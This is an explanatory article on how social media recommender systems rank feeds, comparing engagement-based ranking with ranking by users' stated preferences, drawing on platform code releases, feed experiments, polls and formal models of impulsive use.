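# Recommender Systems Optimized for Stated Preferences Rather Than Engagement

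## How feeds are ranked and what users can be asked

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large pool to show a person and puts them in order. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok and the "For You" tab on X (formerly Twitter) all use one. Most of them rank items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means the actions a service records on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and seconds of watching. The alternative is to rank by stated preferences, meaning what people say when asked whether a post was worth their time, whether they want more like it, or what they would ideally choose.

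People disagree about whether asking users what they want produces better feeds than observing what they do. Critics of engagement ranking hold that users regret much of what it shows them and would be better off with feeds built on their answers. Defenders reply that behaviour is a more reliable guide than what people say. Some also worry that designers who try to serve users' ideals will end up serving their own. These disputes depend on the details of the ranking system, because survey answers can enter it at several points and can carry a lot of weight or almost none.

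### The stages of a recommender

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the usual design of a recommender from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The design is a pipeline that starts with moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for lower placement later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool to a size that the more computationally demanding models can handle. On a service where people mostly see accounts they follow, the candidates may be the posts that have appeared since the last visit. On other services, a smaller version of the main model that needs less computation picks out about 500. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, YouTube's candidate generator reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands.

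In the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate for this user in this context, then sorts by score. Because each item is scored separately, the top of a feed can fill with ten posts about the same scandal, so a last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the order. Platforms have a commercial reason to prevent such repetition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that less variety may be more engaging in the short term but still spoil the service for the user in the long term.

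In August 2026, X published the code behind its For You feed and the parameters that weight each signal, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs exactly this code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the release, reports that for each request the system gathers a few thousand posts, scores them, keeps 50 and shows 35. The extra 15 cover posts that a later visibility check drops. Several adjustments follow the scoring. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. One post from a little-known author can move up to around slot 15, which gives new accounts some exposure.

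### The scoring formula

Some platforms call the formula behind the score a value model. In most large recommenders, Thorburn and colleagues found, it is mainly a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that the user will take that action if the item appears in the feed. The estimates come from machine-learning models trained only for accuracy on records of past behaviour. Each w is a weight that reflects how much the action is worth to the platform, and it can be negative, as for a click on "not interested". No real platform ranks on engagement alone; the sum also includes terms that push down items such as low-quality news or pages built only to carry adverts.

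X's code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and affects the score only if the weight is large. For the same reason, a small weight on a common action can have a large effect.

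A predicted survey answer can be added to this sum as another term. The platform asks a small sample of users about particular posts, trains a model on the replies, and uses it to estimate how everyone else would have answered. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call this "no different in principle from predicting engagement" in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

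Suppose two posts compete for the top slot in someone's feed, an angry argument and an explainer, and the models have produced these (invented) estimates:

| Post | P(comment) | P(like) | P("worth my time") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry argument | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If a comment has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 1, the argument scores 5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.55 and the explainer scores 5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.20. The argument ranks first, even though this user is twice as likely to like the explainer and more than twice as likely to call it worth the time.

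Adding the survey term with a weight of w gives the argument a score of 0.55 + 0.30w and the explainer a score of 0.20 + 0.70w. The explainer leads when w is above 0.875. For example, the argument still leads 0.70 to 0.55 when w is 0.5, but the explainer leads 1.60 to 1.15 when w is 2.

The threshold depends on everything else in the formula. If the weight on comments rises from 5 to 10, the survey weight has to exceed 1.875 before the order changes. If the comment weight stays at 5 but the survey model's predictions are less confident, at 0.40 and 0.60 instead of 0.30 and 0.70, the threshold doubles to 1.75. Readers therefore learn very little from an announcement that a platform "uses surveys in ranking", because a survey weight of 0.1 would fit that description and leave this feed unchanged.

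Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in 2026 that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", 404 Media reported. When people replied angrily to posts, the system showed them more of what had made them angry. X responded by changing an engagement weight. Bier described the change as a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. By JOPR's reading of the published code, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, for a total of 20, and applies only to original posts by people who follow each other. This shifts the feed towards conversations among friends without asking users whether they wanted the arguments.

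### Somebody has to choose the weight

The table doesn't determine whether w should be 0.5 or 2, and platforms choose such weights in different ways. Thorburn and colleagues describe weights that favour one kind of engagement (watch time at YouTube), weights that differ from user to user, and weights that an algorithm picks to maximise an overriding metric. The usual candidate for that metric is retention, meaning whether people keep coming back to the service over days or months.

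Setting the survey weight to maximise retention has two problems. First, Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise retention. They say that it would take many large, long experiments, and that differences between users, which nobody can reliably remove, distort estimates from ordinary usage data. Second, users' answers would count only to the extent that they help predict return visits. Anyone who thinks the answers matter in their own right has to set the weight by judging how much a considered answer is worth compared with a comment.

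Twitter, now X, often changes its ranking weights. Its 2023 release, as listed by Social Media Today, weighted a predicted reply at 13.5 and a predicted like at 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that year that Twitter had already updated the weights file once since publishing it. In the August 2026 code, the ratio was 10 to 1. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log of each release by the commentator Mick, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps. The first two steps each increased the magnitude of that weight by exactly 10%, which suggests that someone adjusted it by hand.

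"Optimized for" is also ambiguous, which matters for any claim that a feed serves stated preferences. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objective. The lowest is the terms in the ranking formula. The second is the metrics engineers use to decide whether to launch a change, typically after a test of one or two weeks. The third is a team's goals over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who did not get the changes. The highest is the company's goals, such as daily users and revenue. A ranking formula can include a survey term while launch decisions still depend on clicks. In that case, later launches would probably gradually reduce the survey term's effect.

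### Three senses of "what users want"

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from a person's choices, and stated preferences, which the person reports. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford illustrates stated preferences with the music he praises in company, and revealed preferences with the music his listening record shows he plays. Economists give more weight to revealed preferences because people say they want indie bookshops and then order online.

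An ideal preference is what a person wishes they wanted. Someone can enjoy a trashy film, say truthfully that they enjoy it, and wish they didn't. Neither their behaviour nor their answer about enjoyment reveals that wish. A designer has to ask about it directly, so in a recommender an ideal preference is one kind of stated preference.

The case for building feeds on such answers goes back at least to Ekstrand and Willemsen's *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016). Early recommenders relied largely on ratings that users entered. By 2016 the field had moved to clicks, purchases and other by-products of use, which are far more plentiful and predict future behaviour well. Ekstrand and Willemsen called this approach behaviorism, and included in it the practice of ignoring what people say whenever it conflicts with what they do. They conceded a lot to the approach, citing Xavier Amatriain's view,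 drawn from experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always", and they set out to look for the exceptions.

Ekstrand and Willemsen's central argument concerns users who say one thing and do another. These users may not understand their own desires, in which case a recommender does well to follow their behaviour. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour reinforce what they want to escape. The behavioural record looks the same in both cases. Ekstrand and Willemsen took an example from a 2014 keynote by Neil Hunt about Netflix, whose key metric was people watching films. That metric could not distinguish a viewer who got value from the service from one with an addiction. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted recommenders that support users' "better selves", and their examples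 ranged from healthier eating to a social feed with fewer "hate-reads". The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment of its own, so it shows that behaviour can mislead but not how often.

In a March 2022 essay, Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani made the stronger claim that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them, according to a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022). They proposed "asking people what they want instead of just watching what they do", as quoted in What I Learn's *Preferences in Recommender Systems*, and using models that treat motives, behaviours and outcomes as separate things. Stray has since built a feed of this general kind, which he describes in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media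 Algorithms* (2026).

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question the premise, shared by both camps, that a recommender is justified because it satisfies preferences of some kind. They conclude that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation.

### What a question can ask for

A platform that decides to ask users about their preferences must still choose what to ask, because different questions measure different things. A question can be about interest (did this hold your attention?), enjoyment, value in hindsight, the wish to see more, or what the user would ideally choose. In the examples Cunningham and colleagues collected, Instagram has asked whether a short video was entertaining or funny, Facebook and Instagram have asked whether a post was worth the user's time, and Facebook has asked whether people wanted to see more or fewer posts like it. Facebook has also asked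 whether a post was "good for the world", which calls for a judgment about everybody else and hardly concerns the user's own preferences.

Users can also be asked about themselves rather than about particular posts. Researchers led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein surveyed 715 X users on a standard list of 19 basic values and compared the answers with their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts in line with them. This is evidence of a gap between engagement ranking and one kind of stated preference, but weaker evidence that users did not want those posts, since a person may have good reasons to read opposing views.

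Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Several said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube responded by using a scale made up almost entirely of praise, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

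The answers can differ widely for a single item. Suppose a woman comes across a long report about flooding in her hometown and reads all of it, but doesn't click "like" or comment.

| What the question is about | Wording | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Did this hold your attention? | Yes |
| Enjoyment | Did you enjoy it? | No |
| Value in hindsight | Was it worth your time? | Yes |
| Wish to see more | Do you want more posts like this? | No, one was enough |
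| Ideal choice | Would it be in the feed you would choose for yourself? | Yes, she wishes she kept up with the town |

All five answers are honest. The next report from the town sinks in her feed if the platform trains its survey model on enjoyment, and rises if it trains the model on whether posts were worth her time.

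## The case for ranking by what users do

The woman in the flooding example gave five different answers to five questions, but her only action was to read the report to the end. Defenders of behavioural ranking think a recommender should start from that action. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes "hard-headed engineers" who argue that engagement reveals users' preferences and that grading the quality of posts is paternalistic, because it steers people by somebody else's judgment. Cunningham, also the lead author of the 2024 workshop paper, wrote the essay at the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on platform safety.

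### Actions and answers

Users have much more reason to choose carefully when deciding what to watch than when stating a preference. A forty-minute video takes time that the viewer could have spent on something else, whereas ticking a box marked "more documentaries" takes a second and commits her to nothing.

The argument from effort applies better to some actions than to others. A like takes almost as little effort as a survey answer, and so does a brief pause over a photograph. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the 2024 workshop had noticed in their own data that actions which take more time or effort tend to matter more for retention. For example, long comments tend to matter more than short ones, and reposts with added text more than bare reposts. The argument therefore supports ranking by actions that take effort, and gives less support to a feed that ranks mainly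 by likes.

Defenders also point out that a service records what every user does but has survey answers from only a few, so it must predict the rest. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predicted survey answers and the real ones, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. But a small minority of users and posts often accounts for most of the likes and comments, so a model trained on those actions mostly learns the tastes of the most active people. A survey of randomly chosen users avoids that bias.

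People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be seen as, like the listener who praises one kind of music in company and plays another at home. This is probably a bigger problem for general questions ("what would you like to see?") than for questions about a post the user has just read. Cunningham found that answers about specific posts were hardly flattering to users. In his experience, most of these answers correlate highly with engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Platforms that hoped surveys would justify showing less abuse or hyper-partisan politics were often disappointed, because users expressed fairly positive attitudes towards such posts. This gives defenders of engagement ranking some support, because if answers mostly agree with behaviour, collecting them adds little. Reformers who expect users to reject such posts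 in surveys are also likely to be wrong.

### Retention as the goal

Cunningham thinks platforms seek clicks as a means to long-run retention, although critics often describe clicks as the goal. In his account, company leaders care most about long-run retention, which they measure with figures such as daily active users, the number of people who use the service on a given day. They would give up a lot of engagement to raise that number. Teams receive targets for short-term engagement mainly because it is easier to measure than retention.

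According to Cunningham, engagement ranking persists because it brings people back. He writes that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1–9% higher long-term daily use than users with unranked feeds, and spend 10–99% more time on the service. These ranges stand for "single digits" and "double digits", so they give only a rough size. He adds that the true difference is larger, since each user's activity gives other users more reason to visit.

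The appeal to retention answers the objection that people click on rubbish. Cunningham agrees that they do. Engagement measures a post's immediate appeal, so a feed ranked by it will favour headlines that look good over headlines that turn out to be true. But disappointed users come back less often, and a company can detect this by tracking return visits. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose.

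Two other cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected show that the long-term effect of a ranking change can take months or years to appear. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula, mainly by switching off the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist to carry adverts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, but after three months watch time had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. A company that judged either change after two weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though its behavioural data were sound.

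Cunningham's appendix puts the point in a formula. Let e be a post's predicted engagement and q its predicted quality, both on a standard scale. Let ρₑ and ρ_q be the correlations of engagement and quality with the post's effect on retention, and let γ be the correlation between engagement and quality. If all of these follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate of the post's effect on retention is

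[(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] ÷ (1 − γ²)

Suppose ρₑ is 0.3 and ρ_q is 0.1 (invented numbers). If engagement and quality are unrelated, γ is zero and quality gets a third of the weight of engagement. If engaging posts tend to be worse, with γ at −0.4, the weights become about 0.40 for engagement and 0.26 for quality, so quality gets nearly two-thirds of the weight of engagement. The more a feed's engagement term promotes poor posts, the more a company that wants only return visits should spend on keeping them out. It can reach that conclusion without asking users about their ideals. Survey answers can also be included in the formula if they help predict return visits, and some platforms have found that they do.

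Nobody can observe a single post's effect on retention, so companies have to infer it from experiments. The best-known of these compare ranked feeds with chronological ones.

### What happened when the ranking was removed

Several platforms have kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Twitter began doing this in 2016 with 1% of its users, who saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. When Facebook tried a similar feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. *Bonsai* (2025), which presents an alternative that lets users design their own feeds, acknowledges that engagement-optimised feeds "consistently outperform chronological or deterministic baselines" at holding attention.

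Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues ran a later test on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and reported it in *Science* in 2023. They worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both services. Meta could veto a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and had no power over the findings. For three months, some consenting users kept the normal feed while others saw the newest posts first.

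The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. If the average user's time is set at 100, that is a fall from 173 to 137, or about a fifth. This matches the 20% that Cunningham and colleagues give for Facebook; they give 10% for Instagram. The study is good evidence that people spent less time on a chronological feed, but Cunningham points out that it did not report the effect on daily active users, so it does not directly show whether more people stopped coming.

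The chronological feed also changed what people saw, in ways that suit neither side of the argument very well:

| Type of post on Facebook | Share of the feed on average | Change under chronological order |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

Political attitudes did not measurably change.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run without the platform's help. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers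 could separately measure the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

Switching on the algorithm for people who had been using the chronological feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), a small effect (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). Of those who switched, 82% said they were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither change significantly affected well-being.

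The people in the first group had chosen to leave the default for a chronological feed. By the logic of revealed preference, they preferred that feed, yet they used X more when someone moved them off it. Their choice of setting and their use of the service suggest opposite preferences, so a designer who wants to follow behaviour still has to decide which behaviour to follow.

Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely reason why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative political activists, and people whose algorithm was switched off kept following the same accounts. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. The researchers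 acknowledge that personality differences between the two groups may explain part of the asymmetry. But if the main explanation is right, it weakens the case for reading preferences from behaviour, because some behaviour, including whom users follow, is a product of earlier rankings.

### Why a chronological feed is not a stated-preference feed

These experiments provide less evidence than they seem to about whether platforms should listen to what users say, though they are often cited in arguments about it. With a chronological feed, the service uses one thing users have told it, which accounts they follow, and sorts the posts by time without asking users whether any of them are worth reading.

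Suppose a user follows fifty friends who each post once a week and a news agency that posts 96 times a day. Together the friends post about seven times a day, so the agency fills 93% of a chronological feed. She may care much more about her friends, and would say so if asked. The order reflects how often each account posts, not her behaviour or her stated preference.

Ranking has also shaped the pool of posts it draws from. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that Facebook never treated a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative in its leaked documents, partly because people had built up their lists of pages, groups and friends under a system that hid most of the resulting posts. Someone who joined forty groups expecting to see only a fraction of their posts would be flooded if the ranking disappeared.

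Cunningham and colleagues also caution that the "engagement" feeds in these tests used the platform's full ranking formula, including quality terms and many other adjustments, and that the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. Part of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore come from terms unrelated to engagement. The tests also measured effects only on people reading the feed, not on those who write the posts.

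The experiments show that ranking by a rich set of predictions retains users better than ranking by time, but a test of stated preferences has to compare an engagement feed with one ranked by users' answers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter timelines, compares chronological, engagement and stated-preference rankings, and finds that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement algorithm picked.

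### What people say about chronological feeds

YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, however, more preferred algorithmic feeds (44%) than chronological ones (38%).

Defenders of engagement ranking will say that the people who like the algorithm are those with the most experience of it, and that light users are judging something they hardly use. But people who like algorithmic feeds may simply use social media more as a result. Heavy use may also change people's tastes. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same poll, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. It also reports that the preference for chronological order depends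 strongly on age, so some of the gap between heavy and light users could reflect age. A single poll cannot separate these explanations. In the X experiment, chronological users were slightly older than the rest, consistent with the age pattern, but they also used X slightly more often, contrary to the poll's link between heavy use and liking the algorithm.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked about each system separately, and 76% said it was a good idea for platforms to show posts chronologically, while 48% said the same of algorithmic order. At least 24% must therefore have approved of both. Someone who wants both options and someone who wants the algorithm gone would both call chronological order a good idea.

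*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other companies have long said users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them. Hutchinson asks whether less engagement would be bad for anyone except the companies. Australia may provide some evidence. Its government planned to make chronological feeds the default and algorithmic ones opt-in, and its parliament then passed online safety laws in November 2026. *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (Channel 4 News, 2026) reports that these laws include an algorithm feature.

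### The subscriber who cancels

A hypothetical case shows where the two sides disagree. A subscriber tells a streaming television service that she wants documentaries, but her viewing record is almost entirely reality television. The service follows her stated preference and fills her home screen with documentaries, and two months later she cancels.

A defender of behavioural ranking would say that the subscriber's viewing, not her answer, showed what she wanted, and that her cancellation proved it. The cancellation is stronger evidence than the viewing, because ending a subscription is a deliberate act and pressing play at the end of a tiring day may not be. In a 2015 paper that Cunningham quotes, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote that Netflix judges a new algorithm by both viewing time and cancellation rates, having found that improvements in the two are strongly correlated.

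There are other ways to read the story. Perhaps she wanted some documentaries alongside her usual programmes, and the service replaced everything. She hadn't said how many she wanted, so the fault may lie in how the service used her answer. Or perhaps she does prefer documentaries on reflection but chooses something easier at night, a conflict that formal models of impulsive use describe. Or perhaps she had been watching reality television out of habit, and once it disappeared from the screen she noticed that she didn't value the service and left, in which case the company lost a customer but she got what she wanted.

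The readings predict different things:

| Why she cancelled | What she would watch if offered both | How she would feel a month after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| She never wanted documentaries | Reality television | Misses her programmes |
| She wanted some of each | Both | Would come back for a mixture |
| She wanted documentaries but was too tired for them | Mostly reality television | Misses her programmes, and wishes she had watched the others |
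| Only habit had kept her | Mostly reality television | Doesn't miss the service |

The service could identify the second reading by offering her a mixture and watching what she does. Her viewing record would look almost the same under the other three, so the service would have to ask her which is right.

A defender can accept all of this and still favour ranking by retention. Under the first three readings, the user loses something by leaving, so a ranking that keeps her does more for her than one that drives her away. A feed can't give people what they would ideally choose once they have stopped opening it. Retention is a misleading guide only under the fourth reading, so the remaining dispute is about how many users fit that reading.

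### Why people stay

Critics reply that people also stay with services out of habit or because they have no alternative. Someone whose relatives all share their news on Facebook can dislike the feed intensely and still open it every day.

These two reasons affect the evidence differently. In a randomised test, both groups have the same friends on the service and the same alternatives outside it. A lack of alternatives can explain why so many people in both groups stay, but it can't by itself explain why more people stay in the group with the ranked feed. If anything, it hides dissatisfaction and makes the difference between the feeds look smaller than it is, because people who would otherwise leave remain in both groups. Habit is a more serious problem for the defenders. If ranked feeds are better at forming habits, they will produce the higher retention seen in the experiments even when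 users get no more value from them.

In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on increased use without detectably improving well-being. This hints that the extra use was habitual, but the evidence is weak. Life satisfaction depends on much more than the order of posts on X, and Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom shift such broad measures enough for a typical experiment to detect.

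Retention is also stronger evidence of approval when users pay for a subscription than when they have a free account. A streaming subscriber pays every month and so has a regular reason to reconsider. Users of free social media accounts have no monthly payment to prompt them, and three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment were on the setting the company had chosen for them.

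## The case that behaviour in the moment misstates what users want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. Her host concludes that she likes them and refills the bowl. She finishes it again and goes home feeling that she ate too many. The host saw correctly what she did but mistook it for what she wanted, and his refill made matters worse. Refilling the bowl might have been the right choice if it had held salad.

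Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make users happy, setting aside the usual complaint that platforms put advertising revenue ahead of their users. The platform can observe engagement, defined as how many items people consume in a session, but not how much good the session did them. Such a platform can make its users steadily worse off while engagement keeps rising.

### A user with two systems

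The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

The names come from psychology, but Kleinberg and colleagues use them mainly because they are vivid. Their model owes more to economists' work on people who are impatient now and expect to be patient later. Four quantities describe a session:

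| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value | What an item is worth to system 2, on average, while its interest lasts |
| W | Outside option | What system 2 would get from spending the same time elsewhere |
| q | Span | The probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested |
| p | Moreishness | The probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries the user on to the next |

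While system 2 is interested, the user stays regardless of which system is in charge and gains an average of v − W per item. This phase lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) items, or five when q is 0.8.

Once its interest has ended, system 2 would like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The probability of at least one extra item is p, of at least two is p², and so on, and these add up to p/(1 − p). On average that is one extra item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. The user gets nothing from the extra items and loses W on each, because she could have been doing something else. Therefore:

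expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A user who has a fair idea of what a visit is usually worth to her stays away if that value is less than zero, even if she knows none of these numbers.

### Longer sessions, less value

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8 (invented numbers), and that the platform changes only the moreishness of what it shows:

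| Moreishness (p) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.83, the average session doubles in length and its average value to her falls to zero. If an engineer raised p in small steps and tested each one, every test would succeed. Individual visits vary widely. At p = 0.8, a visit is worth 1 on average, so she is right to keep coming. But if every item she wants is worth exactly 2, about 36% of her visits leave her worse off than if she had stayed away.

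In the last row, a user who can foresee a loss of 4 doesn't open the app, so the platform records zero items, not fourteen. The fourteen-item session happens only if she gets onto the platform without making that decision. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of embedded media, where a friend shares a video in another app and the user starts watching before system 2 is engaged. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay would end up in the same position, although their model leaves such people out.

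Engagement and value can also rise together. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the content holds her considered interest for longer. Sessions again grow from five items to ten, but now the visit is worth 10. A platform that knows only that its sessions average ten items can't tell whether a session is worth 10 to the user or nothing.

Moreishness can also be good for the user, since the items that are hardest to put down may also be better. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The value of a visit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is roughly 0.55, compared with 5 when p is 0. But a platform that maximises session length raises p to about 0.9, where sessions run to 14.5 items and are worth nothing to her. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to the peak, after which her welfare falls as engagement rises.

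Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, the most engaging content is more moreish, holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. The second case requires no impulse. A long series of instructional videos, where one short video would have done, keeps people watching because they haven't yet found out what they came to learn. With q at 0.9, v at 1.3 and p at zero, the session lasts ten items and is worth 3, compared with 5 for the five-item session at the top of the table.

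They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. The equal-value condition is hard to meet for a feed that mixes news of a friend's wedding with celebrity gossip, but it could hold for a narrower service.

### Autoplay, breaks and going cold turkey

The model represents design features as changes to p, q and v. Autoplay raises p because it removes a moment at which system 2 might have regained control. The size of the effect depends on the content, just as an automatic refill matters more for chips than for salad. If a platform introduces autoplay and viewing of gossip videos rises much more than viewing of science videos, the platform has learned that gossip is the more moreish of the two.

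A suggested break has the opposite effect. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item with little value, little moreishness and a long span because it does nothing to satisfy whatever the user came for. They show that a mixed feed behaves like the weighted average of its parts. If one item in ten in the feed with p = 0.8 is a break, with p and v at zero and q close to 1, the average session shrinks from nine items to about eight, breaks included, and its value rises from 1 to about 1.9. Adding the same breaks to a feed with p = 0.1 lowers the value of a visit from about 4.9 to 4.3, because most of the interruptions come while the user is still enjoying herself.

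Showing more recommendations gives system 2 better options to choose from, but each extra thumbnail may also tempt system 1. If each thumbnail has an independent 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. A platform that maximises engagement will therefore tend to show more options than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct an example in which it shows fewer.

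The model also explains why some people, often among the heaviest users, announce that they are deleting their accounts. In the table, engagement climbs until p reaches 0.83 and then drops straight to zero. Visits have been getting worse for the user for some time, and the last small change makes them no longer worthwhile, even though her tastes haven't changed. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey".

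This complicates the argument that platforms must serve users well to keep them coming back. In the model, the need for return visits limits a platform only loosely. A platform that makes sessions as long as it can without losing the user leaves her no better off than if she had stayed away. Her return shows that a visit is worth at least as much to her as the alternative, but not that the feed is close to the best one for her.

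The problem is easier to detect with many users. People with more rewarding things to do will stop visiting first, so longer sessions and fewer visitors together are a sign that the content is becoming more moreish. If company leaders track daily users as well as time spent, as Cunningham says they do, they already have the figures to notice this. A company could also survey people after their sessions and compare the answers with how long they stayed. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if impulse tends to outlast interest (p greater than q), and eventually rises if the reverse is true.

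### Inferring value from return visits

Since survey answers are scarce, it would be useful to distinguish what users do on impulse from what they value without having to ask them. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta propose a way to do this in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They find the model in which users quit all at once too abrupt, since real users visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. Their method uses when people come back and ignores what they do during a session.

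The intuition is that a session of clickbait may bring a user back within the hour, but the effect soon fades, whereas a session that benefited her makes her more likely to return for days. If she often reopens the app soon after watching gossip but then forgets about it, and keeps returning through the week after watching cooking videos, the method would infer that she values the cooking videos.

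To make this precise, Agarwal and colleagues use a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. If s is the time since a past session, the user's rate of return at any moment is

μ + the sum over past sessions of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit without any effect from past sessions. The a₁ term is the impulsive effect of a past session, and the a₂ term is the reflective effect. Each a is the average number of further visits that the session directly triggers through that effect. The value of a₁ depends on how well the session's items matched the user's impulsive tastes, and a₂ depends on how well they matched her considered tastes. Each β sets how fast the effect fades. The algorithm fits the tastes and fading rates to make the observed visit times as probable as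 possible, and the platform then ranks items by the considered tastes alone.

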